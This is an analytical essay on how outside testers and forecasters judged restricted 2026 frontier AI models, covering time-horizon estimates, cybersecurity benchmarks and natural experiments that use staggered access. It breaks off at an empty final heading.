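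With only 11 scenarios, a lead of three points could easily be luck, so "on a par or slightly stronger" is about as much as Irregular could say. That is still much more useful than enthusiastic or angry public posts, because it compares two models on the same work. Although Irregular tested with OpenAI's permission, its verdict was more modest than OpenAI's own description. SecureBio, which tests for biological risk, also gave a mixed verdict. The railfree version of Sol had the highest scores yet on many of SecureBio's benchmarks and could give experts substantial help, but it did not replace some of the skills they need. The public could not have done this work because it never had the railfree version.

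OpenAI included findings from Irregular and SecureBio in its system card, the document that describes a model's risks and tests. The final edition, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), also has sections on work by AISI and Apollo Research. Readers depend on OpenAI to summarise the testers' work fairly. The evidence in this case is fairly encouraging, since the company published some results that made its flagship look less impressive and others that made it look less safe. But readers can see only the findings that OpenAI chose to include, so a separate report from the tester is still worth having.

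Reports are more trustworthy when the tester has a firm right to publish. When ARC Prize tests a model before launch, it publishes the results no later than 30 days after the public release, and sponsors cannot impose a longer embargo. A company therefore cannot use its funding to suppress a poor score. It can still limit the testing by giving ARC Prize very little time. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that, because the testing window was short, the foundation could run ARC-AGI-3 at only one level of reasoning effort, which was not the highest.

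The deadline is also of little use during a preview, because the 30 days start with the public release. The foundation could follow its rule and still say nothing while only selected partners have the model. For a model that is never released to the public, such as Mythos Preview, the 30 days would never begin.

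## How well did outsiders judge Claude Mythos Preview while access was restricted?

In the nine weeks between Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the launch of Fable 5, most people could judge the model only from documents. Several outsiders still published numerical estimates, some of which can be checked against later evidence.

Outsiders started from the system card that came with the announcement, in which Anthropic described "a striking leap" in benchmark scores over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The card also covered a short pre-release test by METR. According to a summary page titled *METR*, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights on an unpublished machine learning problem, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. METR thought an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement the insights Mythos Preview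 found. But the model was poor at judging which ideas were good and was overconfident in its conclusions.

### Sixteen hours, 34 or 87

METR had not yet published a 50% time horizon for Mythos Preview, so outsiders tried to predict it. The figure to exceed was METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

On the day of the announcement, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, predicted about 16 hours. Donahue first needed a single number for each model's general ability, and got it from item response theory, a method also used for marking exams. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, which allows comparisons between models that took different tests. Opus 4.6 scored 177.0 on this scale and Mythos Preview 186.6. Donahue then fitted a curve to models that already had a time horizon from METR. The simplest version was

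log(time horizon) = *a* + *b* × ability

On this curve, each extra point of ability multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. The curve gave a time horizon of about 9 hours for Opus 4.6, somewhat below METR's figure, and about 16 hours for Mythos Preview.

The prediction depended heavily on the choice of curve. When Donahue used all 19 models with a time horizon, six kinds of curve gave predictions from 7.7 to 27.1 hours. All six fitted the older models well, and the best fit gave the lowest prediction, so a good fit was no guide to a curve's accuracy beyond the data. Donahue preferred to use only the 14 most recent models, for which a straight line and a quadratic curve both gave about 16 hours. That choice is sensible, but the agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because both curves were fitted to the same 14 models, none of them as capable as Mythos Preview.

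A participant in an online forum got an estimate of 34 hours for Mythos Preview from one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. Mythos Preview had solved 93.9% of them and Opus 4.6 80.8%. The participant assumed that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer, with the average steepness that METR had found for other models. The participant used the time stamps on programmers' saved changes to estimate how long the problems had taken people, then shifted the curve until it predicted each model's actual score. This gave 6 hours for Opus 4.6 and 34.4 for Mythos Preview.

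The weak point is the top of the scale, as the participant acknowledged. OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 problems and found faults in about 82 (59.4%). *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from early May, pointed out that the highest fair score might therefore be 83.6%. Mythos Preview missed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed more than 50 of the faulty ones, whether by luck, by remembering the answers or by guessing what a badly written test required. Without knowing the highest fair score, nobody can say what time horizon Mythos Preview's 93.9% corresponds to.

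*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* arrived at 87 hours from Anthropic's capability index, a single score estimated from many benchmarks. Anthropic had adapted the index from Epoch AI's and included internal tests. By its calculation, the score had grown by 15.7 points a year up to Opus 4.6 and by 67.4 points a year from there to Mythos Preview, which is 4.28 times as fast. The two models came out two months apart, and time horizons had recently been doubling about every three months, so the calculation went as follows:

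- 2 months × 4.28 ≈ 8.6 months of normal progress
- 8.6 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.86 doublings
- 12 hours × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours

Small changes to the assumptions change the result a lot because it depends on an exponent. The post's author also read the scores off Anthropic's chart and saw a gain of about 8 points, equal to roughly six months of normal progress. That would be two doublings, or 48 hours. Anthropic had also given a lower estimate of the speed-up, 1.86 times, which assumes growth changed at the earlier model Opus 4.5. The same method gives about 28 hours with that figure.

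The starting value was uncertain too. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) had noted in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Applying the same 2.86 doublings to both ends gives a range of 38 to 480 hours. The post's author warned that the numbers were extremely uncertain and thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

All three estimates used scores from the same system card, but the highest was more than five times the lowest. The table splits each estimate into a starting value and a jump.

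| Method | Starting value for Opus 4.6 | Jump to Mythos Preview | Estimate | Same jump from METR's 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on general ability | 9 hours | 1.8 times | 16 hours | 22 hours |
| SWE-bench Verified | 6 hours | 5.7 times | 34 hours | 69 hours |
| Anthropic's capability index | 12 hours | 7.3 times | 87 hours | 87 hours |

The forum estimate looks closer to Donahue's than to the highest one, but only because it started so low. Its jump was nearly as large as the one from the index. So the disagreement was about how much better Mythos Preview was than Opus 4.6, and the published scores could not settle that. Donahue noted that scores on several of the public benchmarks were close to the maximum, which makes differences between the best models look small. Anthropic said of its own index that few benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely.

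Outsiders also disagreed about what one table in the system card showed. Anthropic had tested the model on a few research tasks and stated what score would correspond to 40 hours of expert work. Mythos Preview passed that mark on two of three tasks. On one of them, it made a small program run 399 times as fast, and the 40-hour mark was 300 times. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* concluded that the model's time horizon was probably above 40 hours. Donahue thought these narrow tasks were not comparable with METR's varied ones, and the table supports that view. Opus 4.5 had done better on the speed task than Opus 4.6 (252 times against 190), although METR gave Opus 4.6 more than twice the time horizon.

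### Ahead of Anthropic's trend, or everyone's?

*How good is Mythos?* estimated how many months ahead of trend Mythos Preview was by fitting a trend to the best scores of earlier models and calculating when it would have reached Mythos Preview's score.

Anthropic's index put the model five to seven months ahead, but the chart included only Anthropic's models. The author recalculated the score from public benchmarks, which required no access to the model, and compared it with models from every company. The lead shrank to one or two months, with a range from about one month behind to four and a half months ahead. At least on the tests with public results, Mythos Preview was a large step for Anthropic but a fairly modest one for the industry.

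In the same analysis, Mythos Preview was less than a month ahead of trend in cybersecurity and essentially tied with GPT-5.5. The analysis put most weight on CyberGym, in which a model must use known flaws to crash programs. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%.

### What METR could measure

METR added Mythos Preview to its public chart on 8 May, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It had tested an early version for a limited period in March, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

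METR's tests had nearly reached the limit of what they could measure. In January, METR (2026) had more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, but it still had only five of 16 hours or longer, a shortage that later hampered its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR runs each task six times, but the repeats add limited information because models often succeed every time at one task and fail every time at another of the same length. With five tasks, a model that has mastered one more than its rival will score 20 percentage points higher at that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

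METR's "at least 16 hours" is a minimum, and METR had tested a weaker version than the one Glasswing partners received, so the result doesn't establish that Donahue was right. The forum's figure of 34 hours also falls inside METR's interval. The estimate of 87 hours falls outside, which is evidence against it, though not decisive, because the interval describes the March version and METR did not consider results in this range robust enough for precise comparisons.

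The result did not even show by itself that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6, because Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, contains all of Mythos Preview's. Mythos Preview could still well have been better, since much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both models alike. METR's other test, with the five insights, was in some ways more informative about which model was better.

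### Epoch AI's cyber index

On 11 June, Epoch AI published a review of the public evidence on cybersecurity. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared the models with a straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, which would have reached the same level around November. The 90% interval for that lead was 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

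Most of the benchmarks measured exploit development, in which a model gets a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four sources:

- ExploitGym, with 898 real flaws in a browser engine, the Linux kernel and other programs
- ExploitBench, with 41 flaws in the browser engine V8, which gives credit for partial progress towards running any code the attacker likes
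- AISI's simulated networks
- an Anthropic benchmark of 405 programs on the Ethereum blockchain that people had exploited in the past, where Mythos Preview succeeded with every one

The evidence was imperfect. Epoch AI had to read some scores off published charts, and some came from Anthropic or from companies it had given access to. Epoch AI also had to guess the highest possible score on ExploitGym, because many of the flaws cannot lead to a full attack. It assumed 65% and found that any figure from 50% upwards gave similar results. The index also left out a result in Mythos Preview's favour, its success on AISI's industrial network, because AISI had not published the average progress that the calculation needed.

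This largely overturned the May conclusion about cybersecurity. *How good is Mythos?* had estimated the lead at 0.75 months, with 2.6 months near the top of its range. Epoch AI's entire interval was above both figures. The May estimate relied on the early checkpoint and on tests where scores were already close to the maximum, including CyberGym. Its range allowed for noise in the trend, but not for the stronger version that AISI had yet to report on.

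The point made in May about price still held, however. GPT-5.5 cost only about a fifth to a quarter as much per token as Mythos Preview, so an attacker or defender with a fixed budget could run it far more often. Epoch AI's index does not adjust for price.

### More flaws, or more searching?

Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark still hard enough to measure how well a model finds unknown flaws, which is a separate skill from exploiting known ones. It therefore counted the flaws publicly recorded for 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview. The number of high or critical severity flaws was 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times that level in May. These counts were probably still incomplete, because organisations often record a flaw publicly some time after finding it.

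The timing fits the arrival of Mythos Preview very well, but the model was not the only thing that changed in April. Partners also had generous usage credits and a new reason to look. Roughly,

flaws found = money spent on searching × flaws found per dollar

If partners spent no more than before, the May figure means that they found 3.6 times as many flaws per dollar. If they spent 3.6 times as much, an older model could have given the same result, provided it found as many flaws per dollar as before. The increase in spending would probably have to be even larger, because searchers find the easiest flaws first, but that is entirely possible in such a large programme. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run Mythos Preview and an older model on the same code with the same budget. The exploit benchmarks come much closer to this comparison, because every model starts from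 the same flaws.

AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even small models with public weights recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This was some evidence that older models could already find many flaws. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so the result doesn't show that the small models would have found these flaws unaided.

### The partners and the curl maintainer

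The partners were mostly impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compared Mythos Preview to elite security researchers, although the model had not found any entirely new kind of flaw. Mozilla fixed a record 423 security issues in April, according to The Decoder. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks described how the model combined minor bugs into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor bugs to fix. Amazon's cloud division said the model was better than earlier ones and had helped even with some of the division's best-tested code.

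Palo Alto Networks made the boldest claim, that three weeks of work with AI had matched a year of manual penetration testing. It was describing several models together, including GPT-5.5-Cyber and Claude Opus 4.7, so readers cannot tell from the claim how much Mythos Preview added. The company also sells protection against cyberattacks, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasize the danger.

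The results were much less dramatic for curl, a code library for transferring data that its developers had already checked with several AI tools. Of the model's five reports, one identified a real flaw of low severity and four were false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

Epoch AI read this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview. That is plausible, but curl is an odd choice for comparing the tools. If earlier tools and years of human review had removed nearly all its flaws, even a far better model would have found almost nothing. A fairer comparison would give each tool the same copy of the code from before those flaws were fixed. The curl result does show that owners of heavily tested software could not count on many new discoveries, which was a useful correction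 to the more excited reports.

Although their verdicts differed, the curl team and Cloudflare both noted that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms. Four of the five reports on curl were false alarms, but the team presumably called this few because four is a small number to check. Epoch AI thought the low number came partly from the model's skill at exploits, since a model that can write a working attack can confirm that a flaw is real. Mythos Preview may therefore have saved people a lot of time even if it was no better at spotting suspicious code.

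### What later models confirmed and corrected

Public tests of Fable 5 could not check the cybersecurity estimates, because Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The best later evidence came from Mythos 5. Anthropic reported that it scored 36.7% on Irregular's test of complete attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. These scores support the view that Mythos Preview was far better at attacks than Anthropic's public models, and that Mythos 5 was a smaller step beyond it. They add little evidence about how well the models find flaws, so Epoch AI's caution on that point was justified.

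Outsiders could test programming properly. *How good is Mythos?* found Mythos Preview about three months ahead of trend on SWE-bench Pro, a newer programming benchmark, but cautioned that the model might have memorised some solutions. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed 65.5% of a different set of software tasks, compared with 45.3% for Opus 4.8 and 40.8% for GPT-5.5, each give or take about six points. Memorised answers on SWE-bench could not have produced this lead, so the programming gain was probably real, although Mercor tested a successor to Mythos Preview.

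The time horizon is harder to check. On 9 June, METR (2026) reported that on 38 of its hardest software tasks, Mythos 5 generally did better than the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 also solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR still could not put an upper limit on the model's ability, but it considered the results consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement".

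That phrase allows a rough check on the three predictions. Time horizons had been doubling every three to four months, and Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February, so the trend would give 24 to 30 hours four months later. If Mythos 5 was near that, the slightly weaker Mythos Preview cannot have been near 87 hours. The estimates of 16 and 34 hours both remain plausible, and METR's tests were probably never good enough to distinguish between them. In November, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined how METR estimates the time people need for each task. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift a time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than the ratio between 34 and 16. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

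Counting progress in doublings is also a problem in itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This supports Donahue's decision to leave out the oldest models, whose time horizons were mostly in the easy range.

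Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticized the conversion of capability scores into time horizons. At an 80% success rate, such estimates were 33 times the time horizon OpenAI had found in its own internal work, and 41 times Google's. This comparison is a good reason not to read "87 hours" as two weeks of an employee's job. It is weaker evidence about METR's figure for Mythos Preview, because METR's tasks are, as METR acknowledges, much tidier than ordinary work.

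*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had also asked whether Mythos Preview was the start of a faster trend. It considered a future in which time horizons doubled every month, but expected the jump to be an outlier. Neither possibility seems quite right. In November, the forum user dprkay (2026) reworked METR's chart of Anthropic's index in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before matched the data quite well. The trend dprkay cites, 29 points a year, is almost exactly the slower of the two rates Anthropic had offered in April. The faster rate, 67.4 points a year, had depended on a single new model.

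METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of how much the new generation helped people with their work. In this small pilot study, participants tried to make a training program run faster with the help of either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The study covered only one task, and speed is not the same as time horizon. Still, the result is far below the sevenfold improvement that a forecaster might have told a research manager to expect in April.

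By September, METR was relying on much the same kind of evidence as the April forecasters, but had far more of it. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

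METR's early remark about poor judgement has held up better than any of the time-horizon forecasts. In June, Mythos 5 still chose poorly which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. In November, METR asked newer models to design tests of AI for its researchers to use. Its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

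## Can uneven access make some measurements better?

A staged rollout leaves some people waiting for a model, and their work shows roughly what would have happened without it. Economists call this a natural experiment because events, not researchers, determine who gets the treatment. When a developer releases a model to everyone on the same day, there is no comparison group. If people's work then changes, it is hard to tell whether the cause was the model, the season, the economy or another company's product.

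The usual method of analysis is called difference-in-differences. Suppose, to take an invented example, that organisations with early access fixed 100 software flaws in the month before they got a new model and 240 in a month afterwards. Over the same period, organisations without access went from 100 to 150. Then

estimated effect = (240 − 100) − (150 − 100) = 140 − 50 = 90

Someone who looked only at the organisations with access would have credited the model with all 140 extra fixes, though about 50 of them would probably have happened anyway.

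The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the model. They can start at different levels, because a constant difference between them cancels out. But if a developer picks partners that are already expanding their security teams, the partners' numbers would have risen faster even without the model. If the partners also receive free usage credits, the 90 measures the combined effect of the model and the credits. Researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts before the launch. They can also run a placebo test, which repeats the calculation with a false, earlier launch date and should find no effect. Neither check would detect the effect of credits that arrived on the same day as the model.

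When anyone can use a tool, the keenest people tend to start first, so early and late users differ from the beginning. For this reason, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of programmers at one company, compares each programmer's output with the same person's earlier output and never directly compares the output levels of users and non-users. Restricted access has an advantage here because users' enthusiasm matters less when a supplier decides who gets access, although the supplier's preferences matter more.

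### Customer support and Stack Overflow

The best-known study of staggered access, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), covers technology that is now out of date. It followed customer-support staff at a large software company that introduced an assistant based on a GPT model, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant suggested replies during chats with customers. Staff first had to attend a three-hour training session, which only two people could teach, and the company had bought a limited number of licences, so people on the same team started at different times.

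Staff with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, nearly 50% more than the 1.7 resolved by staff who never got it. Part of that gap already existed, because the staff who later got the assistant had been resolving 2.0 an hour before they had it. After allowing for each worker's earlier record, growing experience and changes that affected everyone, the researchers estimated a gain of 0.30 problems an hour, or 15%. The gain was 36% for the least skilled fifth of staff and zero for the most skilled fifth.

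Managers chose who went first, so they could have favoured people whose work was about to improve. As a check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used each team's start date instead of each person's, and the estimated gain rose to 0.55 problems an hour. The company had also run a pilot that randomly gave the assistant to about half of some 50 workers, but the researchers could not find out who had been in the control group. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment with a similar assistant at Alibaba, supports the uneven pattern of gains. Customer ratings rose most for staff who started with the lowest ratings and fell for those who started with the highest.

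Region limits can also provide a comparison group. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, asked whether ChatGPT had drawn people away from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They compared it with a Russian and a Chinese programming site because OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in either country. They also used two mathematics sites for comparison because the free version of ChatGPT was bad at advanced mathematics.

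Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000, or a third, in the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but posting had already been declining for years. Relative to the other sites and to earlier trends, the fall was about 16% on average and about 25% by the end of April 2023. The average is rather uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 25%.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

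Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block later that month. Researchers used public records from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to compare programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) appeared within weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban and reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days. This figure covered only releases, which are finished versions of software that users can download, and only programmers who listed an employer. Few of them publish a release on any given day, and broader measures of their activity showed no clear change. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced this analysis. It covered more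 than 36,000 programmers over the first four working days and found no significant overall effect on output. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, perhaps because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and found that the ban reduced productivity by 6.4% overall and by 15.2% among the least experienced quarter. They argued that four days is too short to see how losing a tool affects a software project. That is reasonable, but it can't be the whole explanation, because their own figures show a drop of about 8% in the first week. The two teams also chose different comparison countries, measures of output and definitions of inexperience. With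 so many defensible choices, a single natural experiment should not carry much weight until somebody has repeated the analysis with different choices.

### Project Glasswing as a natural experiment

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) applied the method to a leading model of 2026. He compared 13 companies in Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese companies, which could not join because of Anthropic's ownership rule. He counted the flaws publicly recorded in each company's products every month from October 2025 to September 2026. The Glasswing companies' counts rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese companies', or about 36 extra recorded flaws per company per month.

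This is better evidence than Epoch AI's count of flaws at Glasswing partners, which had no comparison group. The two groups showed no significant difference in trend before the partners got access, and a placebo test with the launch date set one year earlier showed no effect. The size of the increase is less certain. The estimate was about 90% when Mosk used only 27 named Chinese technology firms, and more than 200% with a statistical method designed for counts.

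Against 26 large companies outside China, the increase was only about 40%, and the evidence for it was weaker. Mosk ended this comparison in May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June. The shorter period probably explains much of the difference from the Chinese comparison, where the partners' lead was also smaller in April and May than later. Anthropic had also given access to more than 40 unnamed organisations at launch. If any of the 26 were among them, part of the comparison group already had the model and the estimate is too low. A full public list of participants would have allowed Mosk to exclude those companies.

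After getting access, the partners' own teams found about 32 flaws per company per month, up from 4. But this accounts for only about a third of the total rise in the partners' counts. Reports from outside researchers, who did not have Mythos Preview, roughly tripled. The partners' access can hardly explain that, so something else must have changed too, perhaps the public models that outside researchers used. The eightfold increase in the partners' own discoveries is therefore better evidence of the model's effect than the total rise, although the credits and extra attention may have contributed to it.

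### When the comparison group gets access anyway

People in the comparison group may borrow an account from someone with access. They may also use a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Such leaks usually make the estimated effect too small. If everyone in the first group uses the model, and a share *s* of the comparison group secretly uses it with the same benefit, then

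estimated effect = (1 − *s*) × true effect

In the invented example, if a quarter of the waiting organisations had shared a partner's account, the true effect would be 120 rather than the estimated 90. A clear effect can still show up when a moderate share of the comparison group has access, but a finding of no effect may only mean that the comparison group had the model too.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues acknowledged that some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT through VPNs, so they may have underestimated its effect on Stack Overflow. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that searches for VPN services in Italy jumped after the ban. Bonabi and colleagues reasoned that few people would have had a VPN in the first week of the ban, so they repeated their analysis using only that week and got similar results. But the jump in searches came within days, which weakens this check.

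The availability of rival models changes what the estimate means. The Chinese companies could use Chinese models, so Mosk measured the advantage of Mythos Preview over those models rather than over working without AI. That is the right comparison for anyone who wants to know what the newest model adds. The two teams that studied Italy disagree about which rivals people could use during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues wrote that neither had yet launched in the countries they studied. Bonabi and colleagues also checked whether people switched to GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that the ban did not cover. Output fell by similar amounts whether or not Copilot supported the programming language, so switching was probably rare.

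A model can affect the waiting group even if nobody in it has access. Mosk found that outside researchers who had specialised in the partners' code moved towards other companies' code, where they did not have to compete with Mythos Preview. Any extra flaws they found there would raise the comparison group's count and make the partners' gain look smaller. But an organisation that expects access next month may put off searching its code until then, which would make the partners' gain look larger than it is.

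### A waitlist with a lottery

A randomised waitlist would remove most doubts about whether organisations that get early access differ from those that wait. Suppose 400 organisations qualify for a new model, but the developer can serve only 200 for the first two months. If it chooses the 200 by lot, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways that outsiders can't observe, such as their hiring plans. The developer could give the waiting organisations equal credits for an older model, which would separate the effect of the new model from that of the credits. It could also admit urgent cases, such as power companies, without a draw and leave them out of the comparison. Some waiting organisations might still get access to the new model early, and the results would apply only to the kinds of organisation that entered the lottery.

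Microsoft has come closest to this with M365 Copilot, an AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. Early in the rollout, each company could buy at most 300 licences. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes how 66 large firms allotted some of these licences at random, so that half of 7,137 workers got one. The experiment ran from September 2023 to October 2024. Workers who won a licence spent an average of 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, and the estimated saving for regular users was 3.6 hours.

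Even in this lottery, some workers in the control group got licences, and workers in both groups may have used other tools such as ChatGPT. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had noted in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* that most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the draw because entrants had only a 50% chance of a licence. The experiment may therefore have missed the workers with the most to gain.

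Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports on a randomised trial of Claude Code that began in March 2026 among social scientists who did not yet use coding agents. The trial gave 400 of them free access for two months. After six months, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Claude Code was already on sale, so this was a lottery for a free subscription, not a waitlist for a restricted model. The control group also used AI, with about 25% using it to clean data, compared with 34% of those given Claude Code.

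No developer is publicly known to have used a lottery to decide who first got a restricted flagship model in 2026. Giving priority to the most important defenders is a good reason not to randomise the first few places, but a weaker one once many applicants meet the same standard and some have to wait anyway. GPT-3's waitlist, with tens of thousands of applications, would have suited a lottery well.

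### Effects, but mostly not abilities

Uneven access helps outsiders measure how a model changes people's work. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the term "human uplift studies" for randomised trials and similar studies of how access to AI affects human performance. The results depend on the users' skills, budgets and habits as well as on the model. In Microsoft's experiment, for example, workers used Copilot most often in video meetings, but the time they spent in meetings did not change significantly. That result does not show that Copilot was unable to summarise a meeting.

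A tester can find out what a model can do by running it and an older model on the same tasks, without anyone having to wait for access. Natural experiments provide at most a hint about this. For example, Mosk found that the partners' extra flaws included types that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, which suggests that Mythos Preview could do more than find bugs that crash a program.

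Natural experiments are much more useful for questions that can't be answered with a benchmark, such as whether publishing more flaws helps attackers. Mosk found no sign that it did. The share of the partners' published flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to the same share for the Chinese companies. Part of that fall occurred because the partners published many more flaws while the number exploited did not change.

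The method also needs a gap in access long enough for effects to appear. Glasswing's first partners had Mythos Preview for eight weeks before Anthropic enlarged the programme, and the Chinese companies never got it. The 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 was probably too short, and the one-day head start with GPT-6 Astra certainly was. The US order of June 2026 might have allowed a comparison between Americans and foreigners, but Anthropic had to disable its models for both. Even a good natural experiment takes time to analyse. Mosk's paper appeared in November, five months after the public got access to Fable 5, a model of the same class.

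## How should forecasters treat a model that only some people can use?

Forecasters can rarely wait five months for a study like Mosk's. Soon after a developer announces a restricted model, forecasters have to decide which date to give it on their charts and how much it should change their expectations.

### Which date belongs on the chart?

Suppose that a company releases a model with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours on 5 February 2026, and that its next model has a time horizon of 24 hours. The company previews the second model on 7 April and opens it to the public on 9 June. The usual calculation is

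doubling time = days between the models ÷ log₂(new time horizon ÷ old time horizon)

Here the time horizon doubled exactly once between the two models, so the doubling time is the number of days between them. That is 61 days if the second model is dated by its preview and 124 if it is dated by its public release. Continuing the faster trend from 7 April gives a time horizon of about 500 hours at the end of 2026, while continuing the slower one from 9 June gives about 75 hours.

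The time horizons in this example are invented, but the dates are those of Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Fable 5. In the forum discussion that produced the 34-hour estimate for Mythos Preview, one participant used the same 61 days and the estimated jump to calculate a doubling time of about 24 days. Another objected that this compared one model's release with another's preview, since Opus 4.6 had probably also existed in preview form before February.

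The objection is a good one. A gap between preview and release distorts the doubling time only if the gap changes from one model to the next. If the first model had also had a 63-day preview, the two models would be 124 days apart whether measured by preview date or release date. The distortion is also smaller when the doubling time is measured over a longer period. With eight doublings in two years, moving the last model's date 63 days later changes the doubling time only from 91 days to 99.

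The best date to use depends on what is being forecast. First outside access is usually closer to the day the developer finished the model, so it suits a forecast of how fast the developer is progressing. General availability suits a forecast of when ordinary programmers will start to work differently. The first independent test marks when outsiders had evidence of the model's abilities beyond the developer's own claims. A forecaster should record all three dates separately and leave a blank for any event that has not happened. Mythos Preview would have a blank under general availability, and Fable 5 would get its own row, with its own scores, because it is a different model.

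Even the first outside access can be hard to date. After a leak on 26 March, Anthropic confirmed that Mythos was already in early access testing, according to the market rules reproduced in Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* (2026). Using that date instead of 7 April would cut the 61 days to 49.

### What METR's list leaves out

METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once a model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. It warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited staff and may skip some releases. After METR added Mythos Preview in May, the list still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or xAI's Grok 4.3.

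A measurement also takes at least one to two weeks. METR's staff first get the model working and use a small set of tasks to choose a harness. The main test has about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day, but the software often breaks and some tasks need repairs. People then check suspicious runs for cheating.

METR added Opus 4.6 to its list 15 days after the model's release, and added Mythos Preview, marked "early", 31 days after its announcement. The public never got Mythos Preview, so METR either counted a limited preview as public or made an exception. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a restricted model will be missing from the list, or that a missing model is weak.

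Other trackers can have the same gaps. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, so agreement between the two charts is not independent confirmation.

The choice of dates can decide a bet. On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, traders in *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave an 18% chance to "under three months" and a 17% chance to 4 to 4.5 months. The 61 days in the example fall in the first range and the 124 days in the second. The question uses a trend through several models, which would move much less, but most of the ranges are only half a month wide, so a small shift could still change which one wins.

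### One launch, two answers

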